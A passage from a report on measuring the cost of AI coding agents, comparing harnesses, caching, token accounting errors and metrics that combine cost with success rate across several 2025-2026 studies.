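| GLM-5.3-Flash (yuan) | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.97, 1.06 | 1.81, 2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
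| HY4-Preview (yuan) | 2.41, 1.63 | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.86, 2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (yuan) | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (yuan) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (dollars) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

Each harness is the most expensive for at least one model. OpenCode is the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash and the most expensive with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, rerunning a harness changed its cost by about 15% at most, far less than the three- to fourfold gap between Claude Code and OpenCode, so that gap is reliable. With HY4-Preview, OpenCode's cost fell by a third on the rerun, so its 16% advantage over Claude Code in the first run would have been weak evidence by itself.

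The 8% gap with Claude Opus 5.5 is too small to show which harness is cheaper. When Liu and Han ran the older Claude Opus 5 three times in Claude Code with nothing changed, the most expensive run cost 21% more than the cheapest.

The extra spending with GLM-5.3-Flash had no clear benefit. Over two runs, the model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance.

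### Preamble, history and steps

Liu and Han trace the cost gaps to three causes: the preamble (the system prompt and tool definitions that the harness sends with every step), how much of the conversation the harness keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. All three appear in their records of GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Average per attempt | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
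| Preamble | 16,600 tokens | 800 tokens | 7,000 tokens |
| Steps | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Input per step | 75,300 tokens | 45,900 tokens | 35,000 tokens |
| Total input | 6.6 million tokens | 3.7 million tokens | 1.9 million tokens |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took similar numbers of steps, so most of the gap between them comes from input per step. Claude Code read about 29,400 more tokens on each step, of which 15,800 came from the preamble and the rest from the conversation.

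Part of that conversation is probably the model's reasoning. Liu and Han could reproduce Claude Code's token counts only by assuming that it sends earlier reasoning back to the model. They didn't observe this, because the provider's usage records don't separate reasoning from other text.

Claude Code used 3.4 times as much input as OpenCode because it took 1.6 times as many steps and used 2.15 times as much input on each.

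With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of any harness, even though it had the smallest preamble. The model took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Input grows with each step, so the extra steps added more tokens than the short preamble saved.

The growth formula gives rough sizes. Its inputs are the length of each harness's opening prompt, which can be estimated from the GLM-5.3-Flash runs, and the growth per step, which Liu and Han measured for DeepSeek at 1,308 tokens in Claude Code and 1,037 in mini-SWE-agent.

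| | Claude Code, 104 steps | mini-SWE-agent, 141 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt, resent on every step | 1.8 million tokens | 0.2 million tokens |
| Added text, reread on later steps | 7.0 million tokens | 10.2 million tokens |
| Estimated input | 8.8 million tokens | 10.4 million tokens |

If the model had taken 104 steps in both harnesses, mini-SWE-agent would have used about 35% less input than Claude Code. By this estimate, mini-SWE-agent would need about 129 steps to use as much input as Claude Code uses in 104.

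A harness from the model's own developer isn't necessarily cheaper. DeepSeek's command-line harness made 111 calls per attempt with the same model and cost 1.04 yuan, slightly more than any of the other three harnesses. It solved 21 of the 45 tasks, within the range of the other three.

Different cache prices would change the size of these gaps but not the order of the harnesses. The provider of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 29% of the normal input price for cached tokens, while DeepSeek charges about 3%. Liu and Han priced each model's tokens at the other provider's rates, and the three harnesses stayed in the same order both times.

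### Defaults inside the harness

A harness can also change costs by setting how much the model reasons. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from September 2025, which doesn't turn on extended reasoning by default. It solved 34 of the 45 tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the newer version, and cost 56% less. Two evaluators could therefore both report results for "Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code" with costs that differ by more than a factor of two.

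When Liu and Han switched off HY4-Preview's reasoning in Claude Code, its output fell by more than half, but its median number of steps rose from 75 to 90. The cost fell by only a quarter, and the model solved 18 tasks instead of 23.

A default can also make a cost-saving method look better than it is. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested a controller that adjusts a model's reasoning effort. With Claude Sonnet 5 in DeepSeek's harness, the controller cut the average cost by 75%, from 27.5 cents to 7.0 cents. In Claude Code, the same adjustment saved about 19%.

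DeepSeek's harness requested heavy reasoning on every call, so the controller had more reasoning to cut. The five tasks were also easy, and the agent succeeded on all 15 attempts with or without the controller. The 75% saving is good evidence that the default was wasteful on these tasks, but it doesn't predict how much the controller would save in another harness or on harder tasks.

### Checking a 40-fold gap

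In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) reported a much larger difference between harnesses. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode. Each model's success rates in the three harnesses were within eight percentage points of each other. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, including tokens from failed attempts.

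As a check, tokens per turn can be calculated from the published figures. Multiplying the tokens per solved task by the number of solved tasks gives the total tokens used. Dividing that total by the 50 tasks, and then by the average number of turns per task, gives the tokens per turn.

| Harness | Model | Tokens per solved task | Turns per task | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen | 28,142 | 18.0 | 750 |
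| Goose | MiniMax | 36,950 | 25.3 | 560 |
| OpenHands-SDK | Qwen | 841,201 | 26.0 | 16,200 |
| OpenHands-SDK | MiniMax | 843,286 | 24.2 | 16,000 |
| OpenCode | Qwen | 1,147,740 | 21.7 | 26,400 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 1,546,977 | 27.5 | 25,900 |

The paper gives slightly different numbers of solved tasks in two places. Using the lower numbers would reduce Goose's figures further, to about 720 and 500 tokens per turn.

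Even 750 tokens is too few for a harness that resends its instructions and the conversation on every turn. In Liu and Han's study, mini-SWE-agent's opening prompt was about 1,400 tokens, although it has only one tool. Goose also loads a list of the project's files at the start, and Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses the same working instructions.

The gap probably arises because Goose's counter doesn't add up all the input. With Qwen, it recorded an average of about 13,500 tokens per task, a plausible size for the whole conversation at the end of a run. The counter may report only the last call or leave out cached input. This is an inference from the arithmetic. Vats and Golev treat the total as complete, although they mention differences in token accounting as a possible contributor to the gap.

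If the counter reports only the last call, the real gap is much smaller. Suppose Goose's input grew steadily from 5,000 tokens on the first of 18 calls to 13,500 on the last. The run would have used about 166,000 tokens in total, and OpenCode's figure with Qwen would be about three times Goose's instead of 41 times.

Another possible cause, according to Vats and Golev, is that OpenCode spent about two turns per task without editing a file or running a new command. But at 26,000 tokens each, those turns make up only about 9% of OpenCode's average use with Qwen, so they can't explain much of a 40-fold gap.

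OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK are easier to compare because Vats and Golev calculated their totals the same way. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax, at the same success rates. Part of that gap may come from different run limits, since OpenHands-SDK had to stop after 40 turns and OpenCode had only a time limit.

Even these totals may be too high. The formula adds cached tokens to prompt tokens, so it counts the cached tokens twice if the prompt count already includes them.

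### When cached tokens count twice

*Harness or Model?* (2026) compared harnesses running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found this kind of error in its own cost records. They had originally counted cached tokens twice. Recorded costs for runs in the deepagents harness were 4.8 to 7.7 times the corrected estimates. For Claude Opus in Anthropic's own harness, where only cache writes were charged twice, they were 1.14 times the corrected estimate. The error therefore greatly exaggerated the cost of deepagents relative to Anthropic's harness.

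The mistake had also produced a misleading finding about caching. An earlier version of the paper reported that cache reads made up a steady 48% of the tokens in the deepagents runs. If r is the true share of cached tokens and the total counts them twice, the recorded share is

r / (1 + r)

If a harness adds cached tokens to an input total that already includes them, the recorded cached share cannot exceed 50%, even when every token comes from the cache. A recorded share of 48% corresponds to a true share of about 92%, which is normal for a coding agent. An evaluator who sees cached shares clustered just below 50% should first suspect an accounting error.

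After the correction, the more expensive harness still cost $164 more in total with Claude Opus, and cache reads accounted for $124 of that. With GPT-5.5, the difference was $41.

### Prompt wording

The user's instructions can change costs within a single harness. Weinberger and Hozez tested 18 ways of wording the prompt on 24 small coding tasks. They ran six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5, using Claude Code and a lighter harness called PI.DEV, and collected 4,644 valid runs.

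Asking the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one raised reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4 times across the six open models. It didn't improve the success rate, which was 95.2% with this instruction and 96.5% without it.

| Instruction | Increase in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Develop and compare several approaches | 2.4 to 7.4 times |
| Think deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
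| Be certain of the result | 1.3 to 1.9 times |

Restating the task in more words barely changed the cost, so the extra reasoning came from what the instructions asked for rather than the length of the prompt.

The instructions added different kinds of work. Agents that compared approaches typically worked out and discarded about three of them, mostly in their reasoning and with few extra tool calls. Agents told to be certain kept checking their solutions after the tests had passed. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing test suite six times.

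Weinberger and Hozez also report that the median cost of runs with the most repeated checking was 18 times that of runs with none. They sorted the runs by behavior afterwards, so this figure doesn't measure how much the checking itself added to the cost. The comparison also seems to pool both harnesses, and Claude Code was both more expensive and more likely to run tests.

The success rate on these tasks was already above 95%, which also left little room for extra reasoning to help. Cutting work can cause failures when the instructions are unclear. In a follow-up with an ambiguous task, agents told to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop failed in three of five attempts, compared with none of five under the normal prompt. The agents that failed hadn't read a requirements file in the repository.

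### Why the gap was larger on short tasks

Weinberger and Hozez found that the harness affected cost more than the wording of the prompt did. With the same model, task and prompt, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as PI.DEV, at similar success rates. Claude Code's fixed opening text was 12 to 15 times as long as PI.DEV's, and its agents took 2 to 7 times as many turns. About half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% of PI.DEV's.

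These ratios are much larger than those in Liu and Han's study, probably partly because the tasks were shorter. A long opening prompt raises the ratio most when the run is short. With the opening prompts and growth rates that Liu and Han measured for GLM-5.3-Flash, a seven-step run would use about 140,000 input tokens in Claude Code and 23,000 in mini-SWE-agent, a ratio of about six. On the hardest repository tasks, where both harnesses took 80 steps or more, the measured ratio was only 1.8.

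An evaluator therefore can't apply a harness's extra cost on short tasks to long ones. Claude Code's requests to the open models also passed through a gateway that translated them into another format. Such a gateway can interfere with caching, which could also have contributed to the gap.

### Caching depends on the whole route

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe a study of this problem, *The Harness Tax* (Lawrence, 2026), which ran one model in 12 harness configurations through the same gateway. Several cost rankings reversed when Lawrence accounted for caching. Claude Code got almost none of its input from the cache, while the other harnesses got 56% to 85% of their input from it. Lawrence traced this difference to how the gateway translated Claude Code's requests.

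Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka saw a similar failure on their flight-delay task. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on the hosting service Ollama Cloud, the average run cost $0.08 in the pi harness and $1.86 in Claude Code. The service supplied 97% to 98% of pi's input from its cache, but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's.

With the same cached share as pi, Claude Code's run would have cost about $0.20. The loss of caching therefore accounts for a factor of about nine in the 23-fold cost gap, and Claude Code's higher token count accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

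On the same service, Claude Code got 96% to 97% of its input from the cache with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the next version of the model, so the failure doesn't always occur with this harness and hosting service.

In the request logs for V4 Flash, prompts grew to 164,000 tokens, but no request read more than 17,024 tokens from the cache. That is close to the size of Claude Code's opening prompt in Liu and Han's study, so the cache may have matched only the fixed opening and not the growing conversation after it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka didn't test this explanation.

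A caching failure can make one harness look more expensive than another even though it does less work. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, ran six open models in Claude Code and in a simpler harness, Terminus-2.

| | Claude Code | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved attempts | 28 | 26 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 22.5 | 41 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 18,000 | 33,000 |
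| Minutes per attempt | 11 | 19 |

Claude Code used about half as many tool calls and output tokens to produce almost the same number of solutions, but its calculated cost was far higher because requests through OpenRouter rarely used the cache.

Anyone who uses the same route at those prices pays that higher cost, but it is not evidence that the models are inefficient. To compare the models, an evaluator can recalculate the cost of every run with the same cached share and publish the result beside the original cost.

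### Before crediting a model

Many published comparisons change the model and the harness together. For example, the Terminal-Bench 3.0 page compares Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. It reports that Fable used more tokens and took fewer actions at a similar success rate, and presents this as a difference in how the agents solve problems. Part of the difference in tokens and actions could come from the harnesses.

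Using the same harness for both models removes that problem, but the result may not hold in another harness. In Liu and Han's first runs, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 85% more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code but 15% less in OpenCode. Liu and Han warn against comparing costs between models in their table, so these figures don't settle which model is cheaper. Each model's costs can still be compared across harnesses, because converting them to another scale wouldn't change the ratio between them. Moving from OpenCode to Claude Code multiplied GLM-5.3-Flash's cost by 3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 1.5.

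An evaluator should compare two models in at least two harnesses, and run each pairing of model and harness more than once, before claiming that a difference holds beyond one harness. If the same model uses more in each harness, and the gap is clearly larger than the differences between reruns, the model is a much more likely cause.

Within each comparison, the evaluator should hold these conditions fixed:

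- the harness version, its tools and the point at which it shortens the conversation
- the wording of the prompt and the limits on steps, time and reply length
- the tasks, the agents' access to the web and the date of the price list

Reasoning effort is harder to equalize, so the evaluator should report the setting the harness actually sent and, where possible, test more than one. The evaluator should also report the hosting service, any gateway, and the share of input that came from the cache in each run.

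Readers also need to know what a token count includes. *StateHarness* (2026), which introduces a harness for long projects, reports "recorded token usage" rather than total cost because its totals don't fully include some diagnostic sessions. It also notes that the harnesses it compares organize their model calls differently, so their totals aren't a comparison at equal computation.

Before publishing, an evaluator can check the token count by dividing total input tokens by the number of LLM calls. If the harness resends the conversation with every call, the average should be larger than the opening prompt, unless the harness later shortened the conversation or the count leaves out cached tokens. Goose's average was too low to pass this check.

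## Combining cost with success

An agent can use few resources because it works efficiently or because it stops before solving the task. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator has to combine resource use with success, and the method of combining them can determine which agent ranks higher.

Suppose agent A costs $1 per attempt and solves 40% of tasks, while agent B costs $2 and solves 70%. Each agent may try each of 100 tasks only once. Let C be the total cost of N attempts that solve S tasks, and let s(b) be the share of tasks solved with a budget of b.

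| Summary | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per attempt | C / N | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost per solved task | C / S | $2.50 | $2.86 |
| Success with a budget of $100 | s(100) | 40% | 35% |
| Success with a budget of $200 | s(200) | 40% | 70% |
| Cost to solve 60% of tasks | Smallest b with s(b) ≥ 60% | Never reached | $171 |

If there are more tasks than the budget can cover, A is the better choice, because every $100 buys 40 solved tasks instead of 35. If every task gets one attempt, B solves 30 more tasks for an extra $100, or $3.33 for each additional task. B is then better when a solved task is worth more than $3.33, A is better between $2.50 and $3.33, and neither is worth running below $2.50. If a developer repairs whatever the agent fails to solve, B saves money overall when each repair costs more than $3.33.

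Success at a fixed budget and cost at a fixed target can both be read from the same curve. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) prefer a fixed target in *COCO*, a method for testing numerical optimization software, because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning, while halving an error score usually doesn't. This objection to fixed budgets is weaker for coding agents, because the share of solved tasks is easy to interpret. A fixed target also gives no number for an agent that never reaches it, such as A at 60%.

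### Retrying until success

Readers often interpret cost per solved task as the cost of retrying until the agent succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines this cost for a single problem as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 40% chance of success needs 2.5 attempts on average, which at $1 per attempt gives A's $2.50.

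Under that assumption, retrying makes A the better agent. With up to three attempts per task, stopping at the first success, A would cost $1.96 per task and solve 78.4% of tasks, which is less expensive and more successful than B's single attempt.

But tasks differ in difficulty, as the pass@4 scores showed. If A solves half the tasks 79% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its cost per solved task is still $2.50 after one attempt at each. Retrying until success would cost an average of $1.27 per task on the easy half and $100 on the hard half, or about $51 per task overall, and the cost would have no limit if A could never solve the hard tasks.

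Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by including a human expert as an option and taking the lower of the model's cost and the expert's for each problem. This assumes that the buyer knows in advance which problems to send to the expert.

A coding agent's attempts at the same task are far from independent. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measured how strongly outcomes depend on the task, using an intraclass correlation that equals 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always end the same way. The correlation was at least 0.71 in all four settings. At 0.71, agent A would succeed on only about 12% of second attempts after a failure. Two attempts would cost $1.60 and solve 47% of tasks, instead of 64% if attempts were independent.

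Retrying also requires someone or something to check each result. If a check costs v, the cost per solved task becomes (c + v) / p, where c is the cost of an attempt and p is its chance of success. B is cheaper per solved task if a check costs more than 33 cents. With a $1 review by a developer, A costs $5.00 per solved task and B costs $4.29.

Automated tests make checking cheap, but they can accept wrong solutions. If an attempt has a chance p of being correct and a chance q of being wrong but passing the tests, retrying until the tests pass gives a correct solution with probability

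p / (p + q)

If p is 40% and q is 10%, one accepted solution in five is wrong, however large the budget. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this problem on two sets of short Python tasks, using the original tests to accept solutions and a much larger set of tests to find the errors. The original tests accepted more wrong solutions from weaker models, and some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The models are old, but the formula applies to any imperfect check.

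### Averages that leave out failures

Some evaluations average the cost of successful attempts only. The total cost per solved task can be much higher:

cost per solved task = mean cost of a success + ((1 − s) / s) × mean cost of a failure

Here s is the success rate. Hansen and colleagues use the same formula for an optimization program that restarts after each failure.

*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) reports the costs of successes and failures separately, and its results show how misleading the cost of successes alone can be. The table gives the results for AutoCodeRover, a harness for fixing bugs, with two models. The last column is calculated with the formula.

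| Model | Tasks solved | Tokens per success | Tokens per failure | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 25,000 | 328,000 | 2.4 million |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 51,000 | 91,000 | 0.2 million |

Judged by its successes, GPT-4o mini used half as many tokens as Qwen. With failures included, it used 12 times as many.

Averages over successes also favor agents that solve only easy tasks, because hard tasks take more work even when an agent succeeds, and the average excludes the tasks it fails. For each of 346 command-line tasks, *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) looked at the recorded success that used the fewest output tokens. The median was 24,829 tokens for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for the others.

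One remedy is to compare agents only on tasks that they all solved, as Bai and colleagues did with 230 of their 500 tasks. This averages every agent over the same tasks but leaves out the harder ones. The weakest agent largely determines which tasks remain, and adding another agent can shrink the set but not enlarge it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical study of agent failures, warns that dropping tasks according to which other models solved them generally introduces selection bias.

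Evaluators can control for difficulty without discarding failed runs by comparing agents within each task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared agent behavior this way across 9,374 runs, in which 19 agents attempted nearly all of the same 500 tasks. The comparison is simplest when success rates are almost equal. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, agents passed 91.3% of hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, so the 7.1% saving in input tokens on clean code can't come from giving up on more work. The saving could still be partly chance, because input tokens differed by 3.8% in the other direction on six control tasks where the relevant code was the same in both versions.

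Tokens per success also depends on how success is defined. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) includes the tokens from failed runs in this figure, but counts a run as solved if the code passed all tests at any point, even if the agent later broke it. A user who needs a working final version could therefore use more tokens per success than the figure suggests.

### SWE-Effi's scores under a budget

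Fan and colleagues combined five harnesses with three models and ran each pairing on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They wanted a score that rewards agents for solving tasks with little of the budget. Their effectiveness under a token budget is the area under the success curve, divided by the budget:

EuTB = (1 / B) ∫₀ᴮ s(b) db

Here s(b) is the share of tasks solved with at most b tokens each, and B is 2 million tokens. A task solved with t tokens therefore earns 1 − t/B points, and the score is the average over all tasks. A solution that took 500,000 tokens earns 0.75, and one that took more than 2 million earns nothing.

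The scores under time budgets use the same formula with a limit of 30 minutes. One counts CPU time, which the harness spends on local work such as running tests. The other counts inference time, the time the model takes to respond. Because providers and networks differ in speed, Fan and colleagues estimated the inference time of each call from its tokens:

seconds = 1.457 + 0.00004266 × input tokens + 0.004999 × output tokens

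A call with 30,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would count as 5.2 seconds. The table shows how the five harnesses scored with Qwen3-32B.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Token score | CPU-time score | Inference-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48.0% | 46.7% | 30.3% | 29.9% |
| AutoCodeRover | 38.0% | 37.1% | 37.9% | 33.1% |
| OpenHands | 34.0% | 22.7% | 32.7% | 30.7% |
| SWE-agent | 28.0% | 21.8% | 27.7% | 19.7% |
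| Agentless-Mini | 28.0% | 27.5% | 28.0% | 27.2% |

Agentless solved the most tasks but ranked third on both time scores. It writes many candidate repairs and tests, then runs them all, so the tasks it solved took an average of more than 11 minutes of CPU time, compared with less than six seconds for AutoCodeRover.

The published averages support the change in ranking for CPU time but not for inference time. Agentless's successes took an average of 151 seconds of inference, so with a 30-minute limit the formula gives it a score of at least 44%, while AutoCodeRover can't score above its success rate of 38%. Most of the inference-time scores fit a limit of about 10 minutes much better than one of 30 minutes, but even then Agentless should score about 36% and stay first. OpenHands' token score also looks too low. Its successes used an average of 211,000 tokens, which should give it at least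 30.4%, enough to stay ahead of Agentless-Mini.

Fan and colleagues also found that the average failure used more tokens than the average success in 14 of the 15 pairings, a pattern they call "expensive failures". With GPT-4o mini in SWE-agent, failures averaged 8.9 million tokens and successes 1.9 million. The average for successes comes from only five tasks, and the model was so cheap that the limit of $1 per task allowed very long runs. With the same model, Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, used 58,000 tokens per failure and 54,000 per success. An agent that decides when to stop has more opportunity to waste tokens on a task it can't solve.

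The effectiveness scores don't capture this waste. A failed attempt scores zero whether it stops immediately or uses 9 million tokens, so an agent that learned to abandon hopeless tasks early would lower its cost per solved task without raising its effectiveness scores.

### The cost of reaching 50%

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. It compared three versions of the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. The first was the base model, without further training. The second was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares independent attempts at the same task. The third, FC-SWE, also learned from second attempts that began with the failed patch and the test results.

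Each version could make up to 11 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified and stopped when the official tests passed. The token figures are averages over all 500 tasks, including the unsolved ones.

| Version | Solved on first attempt | Tokens per task to reach 50% | Attempts allowed | Success rate reached | Tokens per task to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.9% | 8.22 million | 5 | 50.7% | 13.57 million |
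| GRPO | 38.9% | 4.39 million | 3 | 54.1% | 6.29 million |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 3.15 million | 2 | 52.8% | 5.08 million |

The 50% figures compare versions at somewhat different success rates, because one more attempt can raise a version's rate well above the target. An evaluator could correct for this by allowing the last attempt on only some of the tasks. This interpolation gives about 7.9, 3.6 and 2.8 million tokens. GRPO then needs 27% more tokens than FC-SWE, instead of 39%.

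Token use per solved task, measured at each retry limit, also tests the assumption that attempts are independent. If every attempt used the same number of tokens and had the same chance of success, this figure would stay constant however many retries were allowed. For FC-SWE, it rose from 4.5 million tokens with one attempt to 6.0 million with two and 14.4 million with 11. The eleventh attempt used about 137 million tokens for each additional task it solved.

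Those retries included feedback from the failed attempt, but retries without feedback also succeed less often than first attempts. The GRPO version solved 38.9% of tasks on the first attempt, and 18.6% of the remaining tasks when it tried again without feedback.

These results depend on tests that users rarely have, since the same tests were used to stop each run and to grade it. The token totals also leave out the resources used to run those tests and train the model. Liufu and colleagues chose the FC-SWE training checkpoint they reported partly by its results on 100 of the 500 tasks, which may slightly favor FC-SWE.

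### The Pareto frontier

A chart of cost against success lets readers compare all the agents without first choosing a budget or a success target. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. An agent off the frontier is a poor choice for anyone who cares only about those two measures.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested 21 pairings of seven general-purpose harnesses and three models on 350 repository tasks, with three runs of each. Only three pairings are on the frontier, and all three use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table also includes OpenClaw for comparison.

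| Harness with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tasks solved | Cost of 350 tasks | Cost per solved task | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 71.5% | $12 | 4.8 cents | Yes |
| Meta-Harness | 74.9% | $13 | 5.0 cents | Yes |
| Hermes Agent | 81.7% | $36 | 12.6 cents | Yes |
| OpenClaw | 79.8% | $50 | 17.9 cents | No |

OpenClaw is not on the frontier because Hermes Agent solved more tasks for less money. Hermes Agent and Meta-Harness are both on it, so the frontier doesn't determine which of them is the better choice. Hermes Agent solved about 24 more tasks than Meta-Harness for an extra $23, so each additional task cost about 97 cents, nearly eight times its average cost per solved task.

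Meta-Harness's place on the frontier is not a fair result because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, it is a version of GenericAgent that another agent rewrote using feedback from the same 350 tasks. Without Meta-Harness, the frontier has two points.

Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that a buyer can also choose at random between two agents on the frontier to get any average result on the straight line between them. Sending half the tasks to GenericAgent and half to Hermes Agent would cost about $24 and solve about 76.6%. An agent below that line is therefore a poor choice on average, even if it is on the frontier.

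The frontier depends on which agents the evaluator includes. A company that could use only GLM 5.1, another of the three models, would have four harnesses on its frontier, at costs from $86 to $389. The frontier also depends on the measure of cost. *AvalancheBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about company data, drew one frontier with current prices and another with a measure of resource use that depends less on prices. Of 20 combinations of agent and workload, eight were on both frontiers and three on only one.

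A frontier drawn from single points can look more certain than it is. On Vats and Golev's chart, Goose is on the frontier because of the token count that appears to be incomplete. Its success rate with Qwen is also uncertain: with only 50 tasks, the 95% interval is 34% to 62%.

### One score or two columns

Erol and colleagues argue for a single figure, the price per correct answer, because users care about value for money. Separate columns for accuracy and cost leave users to work out whether a small gain in accuracy justifies a higher cost. A single price is easy to understand and to follow over time. By their measure, the cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months in the year to February 2025.

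A single figure that combines cost and success can also separate agents with similar success rates. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compared pairs of neighboring agents on two leaderboards where the agents' success rates were effectively tied. Cost per accepted run distinguished four of eight pairs on SWE-bench Verified and four of five on Terminal-Bench 2.0. However, within one harness, the cost differences mostly reflected token prices and how much the models wrote, not their ability.

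The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) puts success first, because an agent that uses few resources but fails isn't usefully efficient. It recommends comparing costs at similar success rates, or success rates at the same budget. Cost per solved task can rank a less successful agent higher. In Claw-SWE-Bench, GenericAgent ranks well ahead of Hermes Agent on this measure, although Hermes Agent solved about 36 more tasks.

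A weighted score can reflect a buyer's priorities better:

score = success − λ × cost

In a weighted score, λ is how much success the buyer would give up to save a dollar. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) tested how much weighted scores miss on eight benchmarks of multi-step AI workflows. The frontier points that score highest for some value of λ covered more than 99.9% of the area under the full frontier, although on one benchmark they were only 6 of the frontier's 15 points. A weighted score therefore loses little if readers can set λ themselves. An evaluator who publishes the score for only one λ imposes that trade-off on every reader.

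Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists accuracy and cost in separate columns and labels the agents on the accuracy-cost frontier. Its tables use each agent's most accurate run, which can favor agents with more runs, so averages over all runs would be safer.

Separate columns for cost and success also preserve more information. Readers can use them to calculate cost per solved task or a weighted score, but they can't recover the two columns from cost per solved task alone. For example, an agent that costs $1 per attempt and solves 40% of tasks has the same cost per solved task, $2.50, as one that costs $2 per attempt and solves 80%.
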